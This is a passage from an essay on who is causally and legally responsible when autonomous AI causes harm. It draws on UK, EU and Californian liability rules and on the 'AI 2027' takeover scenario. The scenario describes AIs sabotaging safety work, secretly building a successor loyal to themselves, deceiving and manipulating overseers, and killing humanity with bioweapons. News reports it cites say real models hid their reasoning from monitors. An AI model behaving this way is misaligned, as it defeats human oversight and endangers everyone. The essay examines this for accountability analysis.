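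The Taskforce seems to recognise some of this difficulty. According to A&O Shearman, it acknowledges that courts may find it hard to impose liability at higher levels of autonomy unless they develop the existing law. Pinsent Masons instead takes the statement to mean that a developer is *more* likely to be liable the more its system can do without humans. Both could be right, because an AI that works alone leaves the developer with no careless user to blame, but its acts are also harder to predict, and unpredictability is the developer's best defence. Mandagere notes that some of what a general-purpose model does will inevitably be unforeseeable, or result from a decision the developer did not make.

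### The European Union: products that develop unexpected behaviour

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability, but announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing the proposal. Sir Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge who chairs the UK Taskforce, explains in *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026) that the EU is relying on its new rules about defective products instead.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable for injuries and some other kinds of damage, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The preamble confirms that this includes AI systems. It adds that a company that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" "should remain liable" when that behaviour does harm. This could fit a rogue AI, and it seems stricter than the English position, in which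 an unforeseeable act may excuse the developer.

A preamble only helps judges interpret a directive, though, and the binding articles are more cautious. They require a court to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A court can presume the defect or the link if it is likely but too hard to prove, for instance because the technology is complex. The manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might therefore argue that its AI had a hidden motive that no existing test could have found.

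The directive gives less weight to human choices than the Taskforce does. If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, that person's act does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Suppose a stranger takes control of a home robot because its security is poor, and injures the owner. The manufacturer would have to pay in full, although it could try to recover some of the money from the stranger.

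A correction published in May 2026 makes the directive apply to products that go on sale or into commercial use from 9 December 2026. Member states have until the same day to put it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024).

The EU's product liability rules may not cover an AI that does harm before its release. A manufacturer is not liable for a product that it neither placed on the market nor put into service, so a developer could argue that the rules don't apply to a model that escaped during testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) lists harm during testing among the problems that have revived the European debate over AI liability. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were split in October over whether to bring back the abandoned plan for such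 rules.

### A view about causation, or a wish that someone pay?

Legislators who ban the defence that the AI acted on its own may believe that an AI's choice does not break the chain of causation. Or they may have no view on that and only want to ensure that victims can get compensation from someone.

The best evidence that California's legislators had a view about causation is that they changed little else. They could have made sure someone paid by making developers liable for everything their systems do, but under the Act plaintiffs must still prove that the defendant caused the harm. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill but wanted it to go further, called the banned defence "specious". The committee wrote that humans are responsible for the harms they cause, however autonomous "the tools they use" may be. People who think of an AI as a tool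 will naturally say that its maker or user caused the harm, as they would if someone did damage with a drill.

But the committee also had good reasons for the ban that would hold even if an AI's choice did break the chain of causation. It argued that the risk of liability gives companies a financial incentive to make their systems safe. The bill's author said it "ensures that there is a legal entity held to account".

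A rule against asserting something doesn't imply that it is false. Many American courts will not let a defendant reduce the damages by showing that the victim's insurer has already paid the medical bills, even when it has. But legislators can also have practical reasons to ban an argument they consider plainly wrong. One of the bill's sponsors said that victims could not wait decades for the courts to reject this defence.

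The European directive is easier to classify because its preamble gives the reason for liability without fault. The European Union's legislators regarded such liability as the only adequate way to achieve a "fair apportionment of risk inherent in modern technological production". They exempted free and open-source software developed outside any commercial activity, so as not to "hamper innovation or research". An AI that a hobbyist gives away can cause the same damage as one that a company sells. The exemption protects a useful activity from expensive claims, as New York's fire rule protected the railways.

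England's product liability rules make another distinction that has little to do with causation. Whittaker, a solicitor in the expert group that advised the Taskforce's drafters, writes in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that liability without fault currently applies to AI inside a physical product such as a robot, but probably not to software alone. The software could cause just as much harm either way. The Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, is reviewing the rule.

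The Taskforce's statement is better evidence for a view about causation. Whittaker describes it as an account of existing law rather than a proposal for reform. If the Taskforce had only wanted to find someone to pay, it would have had little reason to protect developers when criminals misuse an AI, since an AI company usually has more money than a criminal. It treated criminal misuse differently from an AI's own choices because it thought that a responsible adult's choice usually breaks the chain of causation and that an AI's, like a child's, usually does not. Vos's practical aim of giving businesses the confidence to adopt AI does not explain why the Taskforce settled on this rule, because any clear rule about who is liable would serve that aim.

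An AI's lack of legal personality settles only whom a victim can sue, not whether the AI's choices are the kind that break a causal chain. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, recall that Roman slaves were not legal persons either. Roman law made masters liable for their slaves' business dealings, to an extent that depended on what the masters had authorised, but slaves could still act as deliberately and knowingly as anyone else.

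Mukherjee and Chang worry that an AI's autonomy will shield the people behind it. In one of their examples, a user asks an AI for a report on market trends, and the AI creates several other AI agents, which copy huge amounts of protected material. The user gave only a lawful, general instruction, so the user is hard to connect with any particular act of copying. Mukherjee and Chang propose a "legal fiction" in which an AI's goals would stand in for intent, its predictions for foresight, and its safety features for reasonable care. Courts would then use this evidence to trace fault to the humans whose choices shaped the system.

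This may be a sensible way to keep people accountable, but it mostly addresses a problem of proof. An arsonist still caused the damage even if the fire destroys the evidence of who lit it. Hart and Honoré's question remains even when the evidence is complete, because two people can agree on everything the user, the developer and the AI did and still disagree about whether the AI's choice broke the chain.

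Nobody wrote these rules for human extinction. The California committee quoted a warning that the risks of AI may be "catastrophic or existential", but the Act it was considering applies only when a plaintiff brings a case. Under the European directive, member states may compensate victims through a special scheme if the liable companies "have ceased to exist", but that scheme requires states and victims to still exist.

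After an extinction there would be no courts, and the wish to make someone pay would no longer apply. Only the views about causation could still help determine who caused the extinction, and the Taskforce's are the clearest. They would support tracing the extinction to the developers if the AI resembled a child in the relevant way and its act was of a foreseeable kind. Whether a takeover would count as foreseeable depends partly on how broadly we describe the act that the developers should have foreseen.

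## A foreseen AI takeover: did the developers, or humanity, cause it?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which people build AIs far more capable than themselves. In the "race" ending, one of two, an American company and its government continue despite warnings, and an AI kills almost everyone in 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the story one of many possible futures, and they later added a note saying that they don't know exactly when such AI will arrive. The story is useful here as an illustration rather than a forecast because it specifies who made each decision and what they knew at the time, which nobody would be left to find out after a real extinction.

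### Who decides what in the story

The company, OpenBrain, is fictional. It trains a series of AIs to speed up its own research. The decisions that matter most come in this order:

1. **January 2027.** OpenBrain's safety team finds that an AI called Agent-2 might be able to escape and copy itself if it wanted to. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 in-house and goes on to train more capable AIs. In February, Chinese spies steal a copy, and the race with China intensifies.
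2. **September 2027.** Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research, but it cares about succeeding at its tasks and treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoyance. Tests suggest that it is sabotaging safety work, and probes of its internal workings suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. The safety team wants to stop using it.
3. **October 2027.** Somebody leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public is outraged. A committee of company and government representatives hears the case for stopping, then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company.
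4. **October to November 2027.** Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.
5. **November 2027.** OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work and gives it more autonomy. China's leader offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause AI development. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them.
6. **2028.** OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, and the American armed forces take humans out of many decisions. By now Agent-5 is manipulating the people who might stop it.
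7. **2029.** The American and Chinese AIs design a joint replacement, Consensus-1, and both governments accept it in the belief that it will serve everyone.
8. **Mid-2030.** Consensus-1 finds humans too much of an obstacle to its expansion. It spreads a dozen biological weapons through major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors.

Consensus-1 makes the decisive choice, since nobody tells it to kill and nobody can stop it. But the committee's vote is also a but-for cause, because humans stay in control in the story's other ending, which starts from the same meeting with the same AI and the same evidence. If continuing required a majority, each of the six votes for it was also necessary, because one change of mind would have produced a tie.

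### Does the AI's choice relieve the developers?

Suppose Consensus-1 is not a responsible agent, perhaps because Véliz is right that a being without feelings cannot act for moral reasons. Then its choice does not break the chain of causation, just as a small child's choice or a reliably forecast hurricane would not. The people who kept Agent-4 running remain attributive causes of the extinction, provided a takeover was foreseeable.

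Suppose Consensus-1 is a responsible agent that understands what death means to its victims and could have spared them. It is certainly informed, since it has studied humans for years and does not mistake them for characters in a test. Its choice could still fail Moore's condition about motives if a motive that results from training counts as one the developers supplied. OpenBrain might answer that it never trained Consensus-1, and that AIs had rewritten the motive twice since Agent-4. That would be a good answer if the later AIs had come to want something new. But in the story, Agent-4 builds Agent-5 around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and Consensus-1 inherits a compromise between that goal and the Chinese AI's. Much of what Consensus-1 wants therefore still comes from OpenBrain's training.

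If a court or a philosopher nevertheless decided that the motive was the AI's own, the killing would be a voluntary intervening act. The developers would then be responsible for the extinction only under the very-risk exception, which requires that they had a duty to guard against acts of that kind and breached it.

OpenBrain's duty is easier to establish than the decorator's in *Stansbie*. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 in its own data centres, monitors it and can switch it off, much like the borstal officers in *Dorset Yacht*, who had custody of trainees with criminal records. Unlike the officers, OpenBrain also created the danger.

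Whether the committee breached that duty depends on how much care the danger called for. American courts consider both the likelihood of an injury and its severity, and demand more care as either increases (Abungu 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*). A committee member who put the chance of a takeover at 5 per cent would still have had to be extraordinarily careful, because the injury was everyone's death. Lord Reid's test would favour the committee member, since it treats a later human act as breaking the chain of causation unless the act was very likely. It would be strange if people could risk everyone's lives and escape responsibility because the disaster was unlikely. Lord Justice Tucker's reasoning in *Stansbie* avoids that result by holding defendants responsible for the very act they should have guarded against.

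Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would go further. He thinks that when an AI behaves much as a criminal would, American courts should let the victim's claim go to a jury without any further evidence that the developer was careless. This nearly reverses Hart and Honoré's rule, under which an act gives earlier parties a better excuse the more it resembles a deliberate human crime. Ramakrishnan treats that resemblance as a reason to suspect the developer, because a carefully made AI would not commit crimes. His proposal is about proof and liability, but his reasoning applies to anything whose character somebody else formed.

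The table sets out the possibilities.

| Is the AI's act a voluntary intervening act? | Did the developers breach a duty to guard against a takeover? | The developers' part in the extinction |
|---|---|---|
| No, because the AI is not a responsible agent or because its training supplied the motive | Yes or no | An attributive cause, if a takeover was foreseeable |
| Yes | Yes | An attributive cause on Lord Hoffmann's view; on Hart and Honoré's view, they only occasioned it |
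| Yes | No | A but-for cause and nothing more |

The last row is the only one in which humans are not a cause. For this, the AI must be a responsible agent with its own motives, and its developers must have done everything they had a duty to do. They would then be like a decorator who locked the door before a burglar picked the lock.

It is doubtful whether developers who expected that their AI might take over could ever be in that position. Many people think the only careful choice is not to build such an AI. If they are right, anyone who foresees a takeover and builds the AI anyway has already breached the duty, however many tests they run. The developers would need a good enough reason for taking the risk at all, such as that a far more reckless group was about to build the same thing and they could prevent this only by building it first. OpenBrain's committee heard a version of that argument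 about China. But a good reason for building an AI does not by itself justify continuing to use it after tests suggest that it is working against its developers.

### Who saw it coming

People in the real AI industry have foreseen a takeover for years, and their warnings have become more specific. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. The statement did not mention any particular system or explain how extinction might happen.

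In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included senior executives, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The letter, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in part in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns of a "real risk" that AI development will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of development.

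By September, people outside the companies were also giving warnings. In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the sponsors of three state AI laws called on developers to eliminate the risk of a catastrophe from "their rush to build highly capable AI systems". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon of Anthropic as writing that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". In a Quinnipiac poll that month, 73 per cent of Americans were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

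The most specific warnings concern AIs that already exist. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely, and that internal tests had shown these models to be difficult or impossible to control. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

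That is close to what OpenBrain's committee heard in October 2027. Mills's sources are anonymous, and the companies could still act on the warnings, which the committee did not do. But if one of these models later took over, its developers could hardly say the possibility had never occurred to them.

A person could sign the 2023 statement without expecting a disaster, thinking, for example, that the chance of extinction was 1 per cent. That would still be enough for the very-risk exception, because the surgeon at Kentish Town judged Martin Lynch to be at risk of suicide without predicting that he would kill himself. Signing a warning also does not discharge a duty. The officers guarding Lynch could not have done their job by telling him to take care. Kennedy warned Bosque about the heroin, but his manslaughter conviction was quashed for a different reason.

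The worried public is in a different position from the developers. Most Americans in the poll were concerned about the same danger, but very few of them could switch off an AI. They are more like the insurer's statisticians, who can foresee next year's burglaries but aren't responsible for them.

### How broadly to describe the danger

Many people at OpenBrain foresaw that a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, might take power, but nobody there foresaw that an AI designed by American and Chinese AIs would release a dozen biological weapons in 2030. Whether the takeover was foreseeable therefore depends on how specifically it is described.

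In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) argues for the broad description. Lior divides the risks of AI into misuse, malfunctions and alignment failures, and thinks that only alignment failures raise a difficult question about foreseeability. Experts constantly warn of them as a class but can rarely predict a particular one. Lior thinks it is fair to describe the risk in general terms, because AI companies know that the problem comes with the technology and sell it anyway. A jury would need to find only that the harm came from the general type of risk a reasonable person would have guarded against. Lior adds that if courts demanded anything more specific, companies could use the alignment problem to avoid liability altogether, and the law would no longer deter them.

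Deterrence is a good reason for a court, but it can't help us decide who caused an extinction. Abungu gives a reason that doesn't depend on deterrence. Developers choose systems whose workings they can't follow because those systems perform better than simpler, more transparent ones. In reinforcement learning, they specify a reward and let the AI find its own way to earn it. Abungu concludes that developers should not be able to use unpredictability they "engineered" as an excuse.

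One objection is that unpredictability comes with any system this complex, so nobody chose it. Abungu replies that developers could use simpler methods, such as decision trees, whose steps a person can check. That reply works for an AI that schedules operations in a hospital, but no decision tree could do what Agent-4 does. OpenBrain therefore had to choose between building a system it could not predict and not building it. This weakens the objection, because OpenBrain was free not to build it.

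Abungu wants courts to use the broad description only at some stages of a case. Suppose a hospital's AI agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In some American states, a judge could dismiss the family's claim at the outset because nobody could have predicted that particular error. Abungu would let the judge find a duty simply because the patient suffered a personal injury through misuse, misalignment or malfunction. The jury would then consider the details, including whether the injury was "of the same general nature as the foreseeable risk". At that stage the developer could still argue that the chain of events was too unexpected. Abungu's proposal therefore leaves our question about the chain of events partly open, whereas Lior's would settle it.

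The cases on the very-risk exception suggest a way to choose between the two descriptions. In *Stansbie* the relevant description is "a thief gets in", because locks are meant to prevent that. It covers the theft of a bracelet or a painting, but not the neighbour's fall on the stairs. Similarly, OpenBrain's safety team wanted to stop using Agent-4 so that it could not gain power against human wishes. A takeover using germs, drones or bribed senators would fit that description equally well. A burst cooling system at the data centre that flooded a nearby street would not, even though shutting down Agent-4 might have prevented it. "Harm involving an AI" would therefore be too broad, and "a dozen biological weapons" would be far too narrow.

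Another reason not to require foresight of the plan is that requiring it would excuse developers in the cases where the AI was most dangerous. *AI 2027* compares predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the chess moves of a much better player. Someone who bets his house that he can beat the world champion doesn't know which move will defeat him, but he can't call the loss unforeseeable. His inability to predict the moves is part of the reason to expect defeat. Similarly, people could probably stop an AI's plan if they could work it out in advance, so the AI is more dangerous when they can't.

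I would be going too far to conclude that the broad description settles who is responsible.

Yao (2026) accepts in *Acting with AI* that general foreseeability helps to show that somebody owed a duty, but objects that it does not show how to divide the fault among several contributors. In the story, the company, the committee, the President and the Chinese government all foresaw a takeover in general terms.

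### Human choices that break the chain between humans

If the AI's choice does not break the chain, we can trace the extinction back to the people who kept Agent-4 running. Unless something stops us there, we can go on to everyone who made their work possible, including the researchers who invented Agent-4's kind of neural network. Hart and Honoré's rule is easier to apply to the choices of the people who kept Agent-4 running than to an AI's choice, because those people are human adults.

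The committee's vote looks like a voluntary intervening act. Nobody threatened the six members, they meant to keep using Agent-4, and they had heard the warnings. But in Hart and Honoré's forest-fire example, B wanted the forest to burn, whereas the six did not want anybody to die. On Moore's account, recklessness sometimes breaks the chain, but negligence never does. The six were reckless if they realised that a takeover was a real possibility and voted to keep using Agent-4 anyway. If OpenBrain's executives had sincerely convinced them that a few fixes would make Agent-4 safe, they may have been only negligent, in which case their vote would not break the chain between earlier people's actions and the takeover.

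The inventors of the neural network published a general method, had no control over how a company would use it years later, and breached no duty by publishing it. That is a better defence for them than pointing to the committee's vote. An engineer who helped to train Agent-4 after reading the safety team's memo could not use this defence.

A later human choice doesn't always relieve the people who acted earlier of responsibility. The government set up the committee to oversee OpenBrain, so its members had a duty to guard against reckless decisions by the company. When OpenBrain deployed Agent-5 in November, it did the very thing the committee was supposed to prevent. The very-risk exception therefore applies between humans too, and the committee's members remain responsible along with the executives.

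The executives and the committee might say that competition left them no free choice. According to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by going ahead whatever the others do, but all would do better if they all held back.

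A company that stops may lose customers and investors, but that threat doesn't make its choice to continue unfree. The committee's fear that China would control the future is closer to necessity. But by November, China was asking for a treaty. The dilemma exists only while the players can't make a binding agreement, and the President turned down the chance to negotiate one, so his decision is harder to excuse than the October vote.

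The human decisions after 2027 matter much less. Officials gave Agent-5 control of weapons, and later accepted Consensus-1, because the AIs had deceived them about what the AIs were doing. The officials knew no more about what they were choosing than a customer who injects poison that a dealer sold him as heroin, so their choices don't break the causal chain from the decisions of 2027 to the extinction. *AI 2027* suggests that December 2027 was probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control.

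On the American side, the executives, six committee members, the President and some advisers therefore make the last free and informed decisions. China's leaders have also built a misaligned AI, although they want to pause. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a different race, where OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. More people would make the important decisions there, but they would still be a tiny fraction of humanity.

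### Can a few people's choices be humanity's?

Most people in the story play no part in building the AI, and many object to it. By July 2027, 60 per cent of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain. After the leak, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. Real people have objected too: CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 signed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe and strong public support for it.

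We sometimes credit all of humanity with what a few people did. We say that humans have landed on the Moon, although only twelve have walked on it. Lipton's point about contrasts helps to explain why. We naturally say that humans landed on the Moon when we are comparing humans with other animals, but that the Americans did when we are comparing countries. Likewise, "human activity" is the right answer if someone asks whether an asteroid or human activity led to the extinction, but it doesn't answer the question of which humans were responsible.

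Showing that humans caused the extinction is not enough to show that humanity brought it on itself. The people who caused it must also be, in some sense, the people who suffered it. Suppose a father burns down his house with his wife and three children inside, and all five die. The family did not kill itself, even though one of its members caused the deaths. To say that humanity destroyed itself, we need a reason to treat the choices of OpenBrain and the President as everyone's.

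One possible reason is that humanity is a single agent. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organised groups are agents in their own right. Such a group has procedures for forming judgements and goals and for acting on them. List and Pettit think it can be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and controls which one it takes. Companies, governments and committees can meet these conditions.

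A group's decision can even come apart from what most of its members believe. Suppose everyone on OpenBrain's committee agrees that they should stop only if Agent-4 is dangerous and a pause would not hand victory to China. The ten members might then divide as follows:

| Members | Is Agent-4 dangerous? | Could America afford a pause? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Yes | Yes | Stop |
| Three | Yes | No | Continue |
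| Three | No | Yes | Continue |

Seven members think that Agent-4 is dangerous, and seven think that America could safely pause, but the committee still votes 6–4 to continue. Each of the six votes consistently with their own beliefs, yet the committee acts against the majority view on both questions. List and Pettit use puzzles like this to argue that we sometimes need to hold the group itself responsible, as well as its members.

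Humanity does not meet their conditions, because it has no procedure for making decisions and no control over OpenBrain. In the story, most of the world's major powers ask for a pause and nothing happens, because no institution can decide for all of them. Even if every citizen counts as a party to their government's choices, only about a fifth of the world's people live in the United States and China.

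The philosopher Virginia Held offers a different reason, which does not require an organised group. In "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970), she imagines strangers in a subway car who watch one passenger attack another. Together they could easily stop him, and any reasonable person would see that they should. Held argues that they are responsible for failing to do so, though they have no leader and no way of voting. In a harder example, strangers find a man trapped under a collapsed building and let him die while they argue about how to free him. No single course of action was obvious, but Held thinks they may still be responsible for failing to organise themselves to choose one.

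The world's adults are more like the strangers at the collapsed building. Many agree that AI is dangerous, but they disagree about what to do. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter says that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of AI development, and Axios reports that Anthropic called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated way to pause it. If people had years of warning and never built a way to pause, Held's argument gives some reason to hold them responsible for that failure.

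But Held's argument is much stronger against governments and influential citizens than against everyone. A handful of strangers can talk to each other and each lift a beam, whereas eight billion people can't hold a conversation, and a small child or a farmer with no internet connection could do nothing to bring about a treaty. The argument is also about moral responsibility for failing to act. Whether that failure would be a cause of the extinction depends on whether the people who failed had a duty to act, as the gardener did and the neighbours did not when the roses died.

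### Did humanity owe itself protection?

The developers' duty is straightforward because they owed it to other people. For the very-risk exception to apply to humanity as a whole, humanity must have owed a duty to somebody, and the only candidates seem to be itself and future people.

In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer gave a well-known argument against duties to oneself. If I owe you money, you can release me from the debt. If I owed myself something, I could release myself whenever I liked, and a duty I can cancel at will does not bind me. Kantians reply that nobody can cancel some duties, such as the duty not to degrade oneself. Humanity has no procedure for releasing itself from a duty, so it may escape Singer's argument, but a group that can't decide to cancel a duty can't decide to fulfil it either. Humanity's supposed duty to itself is better understood as many duties that some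 people owe to others.

A duty to future people has a different problem. If humanity dies out in 2030, the people who would have been born in 2100 never exist, so it is hard to see how anyone could have wronged them. Some philosophers answer that preventing a long and happy future would be bad even if nobody in particular had a claim to it. They may be right, but *Stansbie* and *Reeves* rest on duties to particular people. The problem doesn't arise for children who are alive when the extinction happens. Adults plainly owe them protection, and the children are victims in the ordinary sense.

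That duty requires different things of different people. A president can sign a treaty and a voter can vote, but a nurse in Peru can do almost nothing about a data centre in California. People who did what they reasonably could, such as those who protested or leaked the memo, did not breach the duty, just as a decorator who locked the door would not have breached his. The duty to children therefore makes politicians who ignored the danger responsible as well as OpenBrain, and perhaps also citizens who could have made a difference but didn't try. It does not make all of humanity responsible, since humanity includes people who met the duty and the children themselves.

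A victim may share responsibility without owing anybody a duty. The Lords found Lynch half responsible for his own death, although they did not say that he owed it to anyone to stay alive. But humanity can't be partly responsible for its extinction as a careless victim in the same way, because Lynch was one person, who made the choice and died from it. If a drunk bus driver crashes, a court does not reduce the sleeping passengers' damages on the ground that the people on the bus, taken together, were careless.

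"A few humans caused it" describes the extinction in the race ending much better than "humanity caused it". Six people outvote four, a president turns down a treaty that most Americans want him to discuss, and billions of people have no say. If every adult in the world had learned of the safety team's evidence before OpenBrain deployed Agent-5, and 80 per cent had voted to go ahead, humanity would have had a procedure for deciding, an informed judgement and control over the outcome. It would then be reasonable to say that humanity took the risk, though the children and the other 20 per cent would have a complaint against the majority.
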